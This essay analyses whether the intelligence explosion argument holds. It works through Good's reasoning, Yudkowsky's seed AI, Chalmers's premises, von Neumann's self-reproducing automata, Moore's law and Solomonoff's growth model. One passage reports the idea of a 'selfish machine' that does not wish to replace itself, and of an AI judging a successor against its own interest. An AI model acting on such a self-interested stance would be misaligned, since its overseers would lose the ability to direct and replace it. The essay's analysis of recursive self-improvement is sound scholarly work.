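# Does the intelligence explosion argument hold? The precedent of computers that helped design computers

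## Good's argument and the seed AI version

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each system designs a more capable successor. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the classic version of the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a still better designer, and repeating this process would leave human intelligence behind.

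People still dispute whether that conclusion follows. Sceptics point out that since the 1940s, when the computer pioneer John von Neumann was at work, people have built machines that outdo them, especially at calculation, and have used those machines to build better ones, without causing an intelligence explosion. Defenders reply that none of those machines had general intelligence, meaning competence across the whole range of problems that people can handle, so we can infer little from their history about a machine that does. To judge between the two sides, we need an exact statement of the argument, because people use its name for several different claims.

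### Good's argument in steps

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published three years before his famous paper, Good (1962) began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers who could build this could also build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and that for a little more money they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". A footnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

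The 1965 version drops the lizard and the baby. It takes three sentences, which come apart into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.
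5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

Steps 1 to 3 almost certainly hold if such a machine can exist. The first problem is at step 4, which needs a further argument. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine can design something better than anything people can design, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

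An endless sequence of improvements may still fall short of an explosion. Good's reasoning establishes that each machine is better than its designer, but not how much better it is or how long it takes to design. If the improvements shrink fast enough, the machines keep getting better without ever passing a certain level, just as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never passes 1. And if every design takes twice as long as the one before, even large improvements arrive too slowly to count as an explosion. So when Good says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumes that the gains hold up from one machine to the next, and that the generation time (the time one turn of the feedback loop takes, from one system to its improved successor) does not lengthen enough to cancel them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that many people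 have since questioned Good's claim.

Good had seen part of the difficulty himself. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the volume added a bracketed note at the end: some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The editor's example was psychical research. Put the design of a better machine in its place and the note becomes a serious objection to step 4. (Von Neumann, too, had used the word "explosive" for machines that build more complex machines, in a passage that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote at length.)

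### Seed AI

Good's 1965 argument begins with a machine that already far surpasses people. Yudkowsky's version begins with a less capable one. From 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and related writings, he worked with the idea of a seed AI, from which the intelligence explosion is supposed to start. His later definition, which *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reprints, is an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Such a system need not surpass people at everything, but it must understand its own code and have enough general ability to use that understanding to improve itself.

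*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) adds to Good's argument an account of what has to improve. It divides a self-improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In biological evolution, selection is the improver and genes are the content. In human culture, brains are the improver and accumulated knowledge is the content. In both cases, existing content can make further gains easier, as when one piece of knowledge helps people acquire the next, but the improver stays roughly the same. Yudkowsky calls such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, better content makes the improver itself more intelligent. His example is seed AI, and he holds that the full form of this process has no analogue in nature.

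An optimising compiler, by comparison, rewrites other programs so that they run faster. It can make many improvements, but it applies a fixed set of routines and stops when they find nothing more to improve, without having become any better at improving programs. Yampolskiy (2015) makes the same distinction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, where a recursively self-improving system must become better at making improvements. On his scale, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the lowest level is mere self-modification, such as a virus that rewrites its code without working any better. Systems above that level improve their performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, and a system at the top level improves its own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level.

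Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, including its ability to make further improvements. A program that trains itself to play better chess has improved itself, but the improvement is recursive only if the program has also become better at designing chess programs.

Yudkowsky did not expect a seed AI to do this alone from the start, and his 2002 chapter describes the stages it would go through. At first the AI helps its programmers no more than an ordinary compiler does. Next it improves a few of its own components, without noticeably speeding up the project. Later it takes over much of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. After that it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, only less well. It then equals them, surpasses them, and finally reaches a point past which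 progress can continue without human programmers.

The feedback loop is partial until that final point, with machines doing some of the work of designing their successors and people doing the rest, and closed after it, when machines do all of the work. This difference affects the speed of improvement. If an AI has taken over only a few small components of its own design, making it more intelligent improves those components and little else, and Yudkowsky expected the knock-on effects at that stage to be small compared with what the programmers achieve.

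He did not claim to know how fast a closed loop would run. He compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where the question is whether each rung brings enough new improvements into view to reach the next. He wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how quickly progress would go after that. He also warned against inferring the speed from human culture, whose exponential growth sets neither a minimum for the early stages of a seed AI nor a maximum for the later ones. Seed AI thus gives Good's argument a mechanism by which the rate of progress could rise, but does not show that it would.

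### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers set out the argument so that an opponent has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, with the proviso at every step that no "defeater", such as a war or a ban on research, gets in the way:

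1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses deliberately loose timescales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, but his official conclusion is much milder, and someone could accept all of it while rejecting an explosion over a few months.

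He gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and sooner. He concedes that every path to AI had proved surprisingly hard up to 2010.

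Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. A method is "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers considers programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably extendible. Brain emulation is a doubtful case, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain, but it could still speed up the search for an extendible method. Anyone who rejects this premise would have to hold that humans happen to be at or near a limit, either of intelligence or of the ability to create it.

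Premise 3 is Good's reasoning in the form of a mathematical induction. The first AI+ system is AI₁, and its creator is AI₀. If each AIₙ can create a significantly more intelligent AIₙ₊₁, and nothing stops it from doing so, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The step from n to n+1 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If people score 100 on some scale and the best system they can design scores 110, then that system is 10% more intelligent than people and can design one at least 10% better than people's best, scoring at least 121. That one can design a system scoring at least 133.1, and so on. The thesis only needs to hold for one suitable family of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

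The argument also need not concern intelligence in general. Chalmers restates it for any self-amplifying capacity G, meaning one where an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. He suggests programming ability as a candidate. Other capacities, such as scientific reasoning, would then rise with G to the extent that they correlate with it. If a narrow skill could drive the process, defenders cannot fully answer sceptics who cite earlier computers by saying that those machines lacked general intelligence. They must add that the machines also lacked the particular skill of designing their successors.

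Chalmers names three ways in which the proportionality thesis might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the human level, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, but replies only briefly that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in what gets designed. His example is that Turing designed a computer and an average person would not have. This is weak evidence, because Turing worked at the start of a field, when its easiest discoveries were still available, and the worry about diminishing returns concerns what happens after a series of designers has used those up. A forum comment, *We might call this assumption a proportionality thesis*,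 records Chalmers's "mild disappointment" in 2012 that none of the 27 authors who responded to his article had focused on the thesis.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war, an accident, or a shortage of energy or money. He notes that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum for lack of resources. Other defeaters are motivational. People may not care to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or an AI+ may see that creating a successor is not in its own interest. Good had addressed this last possibility in 1962, proposing that a selfish machine that did not wish to replace itself be allowed to improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. A defeater prevents systems from using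 the capacity but leaves it intact, so predicting a ban on AI research does not dispute the proportionality thesis, while predicting diminishing returns does.

### Four claims under one name

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers describes an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence, with each generation of systems creating more intelligent systems in turn. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic, states the hypothesis he attacks as growth at "a rapidly accelerating rate" until artificial agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. Descriptions like these bundle together claims that can be true or false separately:

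1. AI can design better AI.
2. The gains compound: a better system designs a successor that is better in at least the same proportion.
3. The rate of progress rises: the percentage gained per year goes up, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.
4. The rise carries machines far beyond human level within months or years.

The table shows two lines of machines that both start at 100. Each gain is half the previous gain in the first line, and a tenth of the level already reached in the second.

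| Generation | Halving gains | Compounding gains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 (+10) | 110 (+10) |
| 2 | 115 (+5) | 121 (+11) |
| 3 | 117.5 (+2.5) | 133.1 (+12.1) |
| 4 | 118.75 (+1.25) | 146.4 (+13.3) |
| 10 | 119.98 (+0.02) | 259.4 (+23.6) |

In both columns, each generation of AI designs a better one indefinitely, and steps 1 to 3 of Good's argument fit both. Yet the halving line never reaches 120, a fifth above where it began, because its gains shrink instead of compounding and its rate of progress falls. (With Chalmers's percentages in place of points, the limit is about 121.) The first generation is the same in both columns, so an observer who had seen only one AI design a better one could not tell which column they were in.

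Even on the compounding line, the percentage growth rate does not rise. If each generation takes a year, the machines improve by 10% a year and take a little over seven years to double. Each year adds more points than the last, as in a savings account, but the percentage stays the same. If each generation takes 20% longer than the last, the gains still compound from machine to machine, but the yearly rate falls. For the yearly rate to rise, the percentage gains must get larger or the generations must get shorter. Chalmers gives an extreme case in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and works twice as fast. The first design takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. This is a finite-time singularity, where a quantity in a mathematical model grows without limit before a fixed date. As Chalmers says,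 physics rules out infinite growth, though a process could follow the curve for some distance before it hit a limit.

Generation time matters just as much for how soon machines far surpass people. One of the figures Chalmers uses for superintelligence is a hundredfold increase. At 10% per generation, that takes 49 generations, which is half a century at one generation a year and about four years at one a month. In the monthly case, machines would far surpass people within a few years even though the percentage gain per generation never rose. Good described "explosive" as faster than any science has ever moved, which would cover this steady growth too.

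Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the pile had reached 1.0006 with its promptly released neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not use the reactor to infer how AI will behave. For AI, he asks how much further a system improves when it puts its improvements back into its own design, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Depending on those returns, he foresees a "fizzle", a gradual "combustion" in which AI speeds up the whole economy, or an explosion.

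Sceptics say there has never been a runaway, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising because of its own results while outside inputs do not grow. The definition includes the condition about inputs because a field can also speed up when investors add money, people and hardware. In a partial loop, that kind of acceleration is easy to mistake for an effect of the machines themselves.

Good's argument therefore leaves two questions open. The first is whether the past eighty years or so of people using machines to build better machines count as evidence against him, or whether those cases were too unlike the one he had in mind. The second is how large the returns from each round of improvement must be, and how quickly the rounds must follow one another, before progress becomes self-reinforcing.

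## Von Neumann's machines as a precedent

The sceptics' history begins with the electronic computer. In June 1945, von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* described a planned machine that would keep its instructions and data in the same memory. A few years later he worked out how a machine could build one more complex than itself. Both ideas sound close to what Good had in mind, so we need to know what each made possible.

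### Instructions as data

The EDVAC was to succeed ENIAC, an electronic computer that J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had designed at the University of Pennsylvania. To give ENIAC a new problem, people had to plug in cables and set switches by hand. Eckert estimated that this equipment held about 7,000 digits of instructions and data, while ENIAC's writable electronic memory held only 200. He argued for storing programs inside the machine because this would cut the set-up time, and designers would no longer have to decide in advance how much memory to reserve for instructions and how much for data.

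The memory of such a machine consists of numbered locations, each holding a number. Some of these numbers are data. Others are coded instructions, in which one part of the number stands for an operation, such as addition, and another part gives the location to which the operation applies. The control unit fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next location, unless an instruction sends it elsewhere. Since an instruction is a number in memory, another instruction can do arithmetic on it. For example, to add up the hundred numbers in locations 500 to 599, a program can use a single instruction, "add the number in location 500", and another that increases the 500 by 1 after each use. In the same way, a program can write an entire new program for the machine to run.

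Von Neumann's original design allowed less than this. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) points out that one of the 32 bits in each memory location marked its content as instruction or data, and that a program could overwrite only the address part of an instruction. It could change "add the number in location 500" to refer to location 501, but could not change the addition to a subtraction. Later designs, including one by von Neumann's own group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, dropped the restriction. Early programmers altered addresses all the time, to repeat a calculation or to choose between alternatives, until new kinds of instruction made most of this unnecessary. Programmers have for decades regarded code that rewrites itself while running as bad practice. It is now used mainly in system software, such as the loader that places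 other programs in memory.

Computers have thus been able to rewrite their own programs since about 1950, and programmers have used this mostly for bookkeeping. Being able to write any program does not enable a computer to tell which programs are worth writing. Manchester University's "Baby", a small prototype that ran its first program in June 1948, had a memory of 32 words of 32 bits each. Those 1,024 bits can form about 10³⁰⁸ different patterns, almost all of them useless as programs. Nothing in the stored-program design favours the useful ones, so a person or another program has to identify which changes would be improvements.

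Mauchly described the benefit in similar terms in 1947. He explained that when one instruction can modify another, the programmer no longer has to write out all the successive variations of a sequence of instructions, because the machine does it. The programmer still has to devise the sequence and the rule for varying it.

### Who designed the stored-program computer

*Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about a biography of von Neumann, gives him too much credit when it opens by saying that he invented the digital computer. ENIAC was already a digital computer, and he joined the EDVAC project as a consultant in 1944. The EDVAC report circulated under his name, although Eckert and Mauchly had created at least some of the ideas in it, and historians have argued heatedly ever since about how to divide the credit. The historian Brian Randell, quoted in the Computer History Museum's *What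 Happened on June 30th*, makes the narrower claim that the report is generally accepted as the first documented discussion of the advantages of using one large memory for both instructions and data. Von Neumann could have heard the idea from colleagues and still been the first to write it down.

In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, an imaginary device that reads a description of any other computing machine from a tape and then does what that machine would do. Some writers see the stored-program computer as this idea turned into hardware, and a few call Turing its true inventor. Haigh and colleagues are doubtful, because the people building computers in the 1940s seldom referred to his theoretical work. Whether he influenced von Neumann is still an open question. Turing did design a stored-program computer of his own, the ACE. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*,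 he and his group wrote a library of programs for it in 1946, before it was built.

Several other teams then had to get the design to work, and their main difficulty was memory. Eckert's mercury delay line stored numbers as pulses of sound circulating through a tube of mercury, and the Manchester group stored them as charges on the screen of a cathode ray tube. Both devices were unreliable. The Baby only ran test programs before its builders took it apart to make a larger machine. Cambridge University's EDSAC, which ran its first programs in May 1949, was the first purpose-built machine of the new type to go into regular use. In early 1948 a team working with von Neumann had also converted ENIAC to run programs in the new style, though it held the instructions in a memory that programs could not alter. Even with the plan, some of the ablest engineers and mathematicians of the time took almost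 four years to produce a practical machine.

### A machine that builds a more complex machine

Von Neumann presented his second idea, about construction, in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited them after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). An automaton here is a machine that follows definite rules. Von Neumann began by observing that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. It seems that any machine must be, because it has to contain both a full description of its product and the means of carrying out that description. Yet he also observed that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and through evolution have produced far more complicated descendants.

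To resolve the contradiction, he imagined a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts floating in it, among them rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that join or cut connections, and elements that perform logical operations. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A chain of girders, with side pieces present or absent to stand for ones and zeros, can carry a coded description of any machine X. Call this description φ(X).
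2. A constructor, A, reads φ(X), collects the necessary parts and builds X, using up the description as it goes.
3. A copier, B, makes two copies of any description it receives, without interpreting it.
4. A controller, C, has B copy φ(X), has A build X from one of the copies, and attaches the other copy to the finished X.
5. Now let X be the combination A+B+C. When A+B+C receives φ(A+B+C), it builds another A+B+C and gives it the same description, so the machine has reproduced.

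The separate copier makes this possible. If the machine had to contain a complete description of itself, the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having A carry out the chain as instructions and B copy it without interpreting it.

With one more step, the machine can build something more complex than itself. If D is any further piece of machinery and A+B+C is given the description φ(A+B+C+D), it will build a machine that can do everything its parent could and also whatever D does. If something then alters the part of the description that specifies D, all later generations inherit the change. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin stress in *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, that von Neumann wanted highly complex machines that could solve real scientific and engineering problems, and that he saw reproduction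 and evolution as a means to get them.

Von Neumann concluded that below some critical size, every machine that builds another builds a simpler one, and he called this kind of synthesis "degenerative". Above that size, synthesis "can become explosive", with each machine producing others "which are more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of elementary parts, but said he had no good estimate.

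### What the construction proves

Von Neumann refuted the belief that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. If true, that belief would have defeated Good's argument at the start, so refuting it helps the defenders' case. His claim about a threshold is less secure. He admitted that it would remain a "vague statement" until someone defined complexity properly, and he himself used the word sometimes for the number of parts in a machine and sometimes for its "potentiality to do things", meaning how difficult and involved its operations are. The construction shows that a machine can build one with more parts, but whether the larger machine can also do more depends on what D, the added part, is.

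Von Neumann conceded that the constructor builds an object only after it has received a complete description of it, and that this description is as complex as the object itself. His machine therefore builds a more complex successor without designing it. The design must come from an engineer who writes the description, or from chance alterations to the description and a process that weeds out the bad ones. Good's ultraintelligent machine, by contrast, would work out the design itself. In 2015, Yampolskiy still considered it the fundamental open problem of the field whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one.

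Chance alterations proved a weak substitute for a designer in the first computer experiments that used them. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli came to Princeton to study artificial evolution on the machine that von Neumann's group had built. He had started by hand, on graph paper, with a row of squares in which each whole number copied itself into other squares and collisions between copies produced mutations. The numbers reproduced, mutated and adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli saw that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He got further when he changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby. Groups of cooperating numbers then appeared, and the evolved groups survived better in competitions.

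In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli had the groups play a simple game for disputed territory. In several runs the share of groups that played with any skill rose over time, but results varied between runs, and in at least one a parasite evolved and stopped the improvement. So reproduction with heritable changes can increase ability, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Von Neumann's construction does not determine a speed, either. Suppose that each machine takes a year to build a copy. One machine becomes two after a year, four after two years and about a million after twenty. This growth is explosive in the everyday sense, but the doubling time stays at one year, and the millionth machine can do no more than the first. The growth also ends when the parts run out, but von Neumann assumed an unlimited supply and set aside the question of energy. He completed a detailed design only for a version on a grid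 of squares, in which a single machine with its description took up about 200,000 squares. No one ran even a simplified version of it on a computer until 1995.

The construction involves no intelligence. The constructor follows instructions, the copier duplicates them, and the controller runs the two in the right order. None of them has to learn anything or solve a problem whose solution is not already in its description.

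lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists these remarks as a precursor of the intelligence explosion and judges that von Neumann "came very close" to stating the idea. He did have its general shape, a threshold beyond which each machine makes a better one. But his threshold is a level of complexity at which machines can build their betters from a given plan, and Good's argument needs a level of ability at which they can draw up the plan. A machine could be far above von Neumann's threshold and still be unable to design anything.

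A second report of von Neumann's views comes from his friend, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. In a tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life, which seemed to the two men to be leading towards some essential "singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. People who write about the intelligence explosion often trace their use of "singularity" to this passage, but the remark was about technology in general and did not mention machines that design their successors. Turing was more specific in a 1951 lecture, which lukeprog also quotes. He thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". So at least one pioneer of computing expected machines to overtake people,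 and he thought the process that would lead to this had yet to start.

### The precedent stated as an argument

Sceptics can draw on this history to argue against Good. The following version is a reconstruction, which puts their case in steps so that each can be tested:

1. Exceptionally able people designed machines that outdid them at calculation.
2. Those machines helped people to design better machines.
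3. No runaway followed.
4. So a machine that outdoes its designers, and helps to design its own successor, need not start a runaway.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows, because a single counterexample shows that something need not happen. But "outdoes its designers" can mean two things. Good meant a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, whereas the computers of the 1940s surpassed people at arithmetic.

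The first computers relied on speed, carrying out long series of simple operations. In his Illinois lectures, von Neumann used rough figures to work out how reliable the components of a computer and a brain have to be. He assumed that a computer had 5,000 vacuum tubes, each acting 100,000 times a second, and that the human nervous system had 10 billion neurons, each acting ten times a second. A tube was therefore 10,000 times as fast as a neuron, but the whole nervous system performed 100 billion operations a second, 200 times the computer's 500 million. These figures are too crude to measure intelligence, but they don't support the idea that the first computers were more intelligent than their designers.

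Von Neumann thought it meaningless to call a computer fast or slow without saying what problems it was for. In 1949 engineers had a rough idea of how to build a machine for typical problems of mathematical analysis, such as inverting a matrix. He doubted they could build a very good one for number theory without knowing more about the statistical properties of its problems, and he thought they had very little idea of how to design good machines for combinatorics or for translating a text. An anecdote in *Book Review* illustrates the same point. Some scientists asked von Neumann to help them design a new computer for a problem that existing ones could not handle. He thought for a while, told them they did not need the computer, and gave them the solution. The story goes back to an unattributed passage in a 1957 magazine obituary, so it may be a legend. Still, it is plausible that the machine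 was better at carrying out a calculation and von Neumann was better at seeing which calculation to do, or how to avoid it.

In Chalmers's version of the argument, a narrow skill could be enough to start an explosion, so the calculators' lack of general intelligence does not settle the matter. If faster calculation had proportionately improved the ability to build faster calculators, arithmetic alone could have started one.

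The development of the EDVAC design suggests that the improvement in early computers did not come from faster calculation. ENIAC had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, 11,000 of them in its tiny high-speed memory, and each of its twenty or so separate stores had its own circuits for addition. EDSAC, which followed the EDVAC design, was more flexible and needed only about 3,000 tubes, because it stored numbers in mercury delay lines and did all additions in one central unit. Engineers reached these solutions by thinking about what was wrong with ENIAC. A machine that did ENIAC's sums a thousand times faster would not have helped them find the solutions sooner or made the delay lines more reliable.

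This also weakens the second step of the sceptics' argument, at least for the 1940s. ENIAC helped its successors mainly because its designers learned from it what to avoid. Computers began to help more directly once they could handle programs as data. EDSAC's builders assembled the first library of subroutines (ready-made pieces of program) and pioneered the assembler, a program that translates instructions from a form convenient for people into the machine's numerical code, so the machine did some of the clerical work of programming. Compilers and chip-design software, which came later, support the second step much more strongly.

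Even where computers did help, the benefit depended on how much of the work they took over. Suppose calculation makes up a tenth of the work of designing a computer. Even a machine that calculates instantly would shorten the project by only 10%. Each generation of machines could then be vastly better than the last at calculation, while the time needed to design the next generation hardly changed.

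People did the remaining nine tenths of the work, and their minds stayed the same. For this reason, Yampolskiy does not count such progress as self-improvement in the full sense. Computer scientists build better and better software with better and better tools, but "the scientists themselves remain unenhanced". He calls this indirect recursive improvement. In the direct kind, the system makes all the modifications to itself. Von Neumann could use a computer to calculate, but not to redesign his own brain or make a copy of himself.

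Sceptics can answer that it is arbitrary to count only the human brain as the designer. A person with a computer can design things that the same person could not design alone, so the relevant designer is the team together with its tools, and that combination did improve with each generation of computers. This is a fair reply, and it makes the history of computing a case of feedback. The feedback was only partial, though, because each generation also depended on human insight, laboratory work and manufacturing, and better calculators did little to speed up human insight.

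Sceptics can base a better objection on the phrase "exceptionally able people" in the first step than on the calculators. Turing, whom Chalmers cited in support of his proportionality thesis, was working on the problem at about the same time as von Neumann, Eckert and Mauchly, and they still needed one another's ideas and several years of experiments with unreliable memory devices. Outstanding intelligence was perhaps necessary, but it did not remove the other obstacles. Someone who expects each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in design ability has to explain why those obstacles would matter less to a machine. One possible explanation is that people could copy an able machine thousands of times and run it day and night.

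The third step is true in the strict sense of "runaway", but progress did not stop. In 1949 von Neumann thought it quite possible that engineers were already near the limit of the complexity they could achieve in machines without fundamental new insights into the theory of information. He cautioned that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later". Computers did become enormously more complex, but many more people and much more money went into making them so.

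The conclusion therefore holds only for a machine that outdoes its designers at something other than design. This refutes the loose idea that any machine better than its makers must start an explosion, but Good did not hold that idea. A closer precedent would be machines that did part of the design work themselves. EDSAC's assembler is a small early example, and in the following decades programs took over much more of the work of making software and chips.

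## Computers, compilers and design tools that improve their successors

Chips are the clearest case of machines helping people make better machines. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, few enough for people to draw the layout by hand. In 1973 engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, released SPICE, a program that calculates how a circuit will behave before anyone builds it. Later processors had hundreds of millions and then billions of transistors, too many for anyone to design on paper. Software running on earlier chips now arranges the transistors and the wires between them, simulates the design to find logical errors and estimate its speed, and sometimes proves mathematically that a circuit computes what it should.

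The number of transistors on a chip then doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the end of that period, engineers were working with chips around two million times as dense as those of the early 1970s, yet the next doubling still took about two years. If better computers speed up the design of computers, we would expect the doubling time to have shrunk.

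### Why Moore's law did not speed up

One possible explanation is that the engineers were never limited by computing power. In a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of such a feedback loop by improving the machines, holding everything else fixed, and seeing how much faster progress becomes. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagines Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, and then receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they can use the speed but not learn the technology. He guessed that this would make very little difference. His doubling time of eighteen months might become nineteen with the old computers and seventeen with the new ones.

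A commenter objected that nobody could simulate the latest designs on 1998 hardware, and that engineers had needed better simulations for each step from 65-nanometre manufacturing to 45 and then 32. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together and still spend only a small part of its income on them, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be harder. Another commenter thought the real bottleneck was getting the smaller circuits to work reliably. No one in the exchange gave figures, so Yudkowsky's estimate of one month either way is a guess.

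Both sides may be right, because an input can be indispensable without determining how fast the work goes. Intel would come to a halt without its design software, but if the software ran twice as fast, the engineers might still be waiting for experiments, factory equipment and good ideas.

A second explanation is that each doubling was harder than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, where they define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, productivity falls by the same factor. They found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) put the average fall in research productivity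 for chips at 6.8% a year. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and for the American economy as a whole it has dropped by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

Chip researchers in the 2010s had far better computers than those in the 1970s, yet each added only about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Better tools evidently did not make up for harder problems. They may still have helped a great deal, since productivity could have fallen much further without them, and the 18-fold figure does not separate what people contributed from what their computers did. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast and used up the easier ideas sooner. The growth of chips was not a runaway process, because keeping it steady took a growing number of researchers.

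Some sceptics have a simpler account, in which each generation of chips takes about twice as much computing power to design as the one before. Since the computers used to design it are also twice as fast, the work takes the same time. These sceptics see this as an example of a general rule that each equal step in capability requires twice the resources. Chess programs are another example, since they gain roughly the same number of rating points with every doubling of computing power.

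This would explain a constant doubling time exactly, but only if computing power sets the pace of chip design, which Yudkowsky denied. The general rule also has exceptions, because a better method can save far more work than a faster machine. RSA-129 is a 129-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge in 1977, expecting factoring it to take quadrillions of years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found better algorithms.

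### If machines did all the research

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff asked in 1985 what would happen to the growth of computing if machines joined the research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the simplest form of Solomonoff's model. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to keep doubling computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems now run twice as fast, so the same amount of research takes one year, then six months, and so on. The times shrink as in Chalmers's extreme case, and the model reaches a finite-time singularity after four years.

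The model becomes absurd before the four years are up. Each doubling requires someone to design a new chip, manufacture it and move the AI researchers onto it, yet the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes.

Solomonoff's own version is more gradual, because it starts with human researchers and adds machines as money allows. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he uses *c* for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together and setting the human community at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, also 1 at the start, and *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers. He assumes that

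d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

In other words, money buys machine researchers at the going price, and the percentage growth of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. He chose the constant *A* so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. Combining the equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because of the *c*² term, a community twice as large eventually grows about four times as fast, and *c* becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive spending. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, that date is about 4½ years away. With a tenth of the spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21½. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing.

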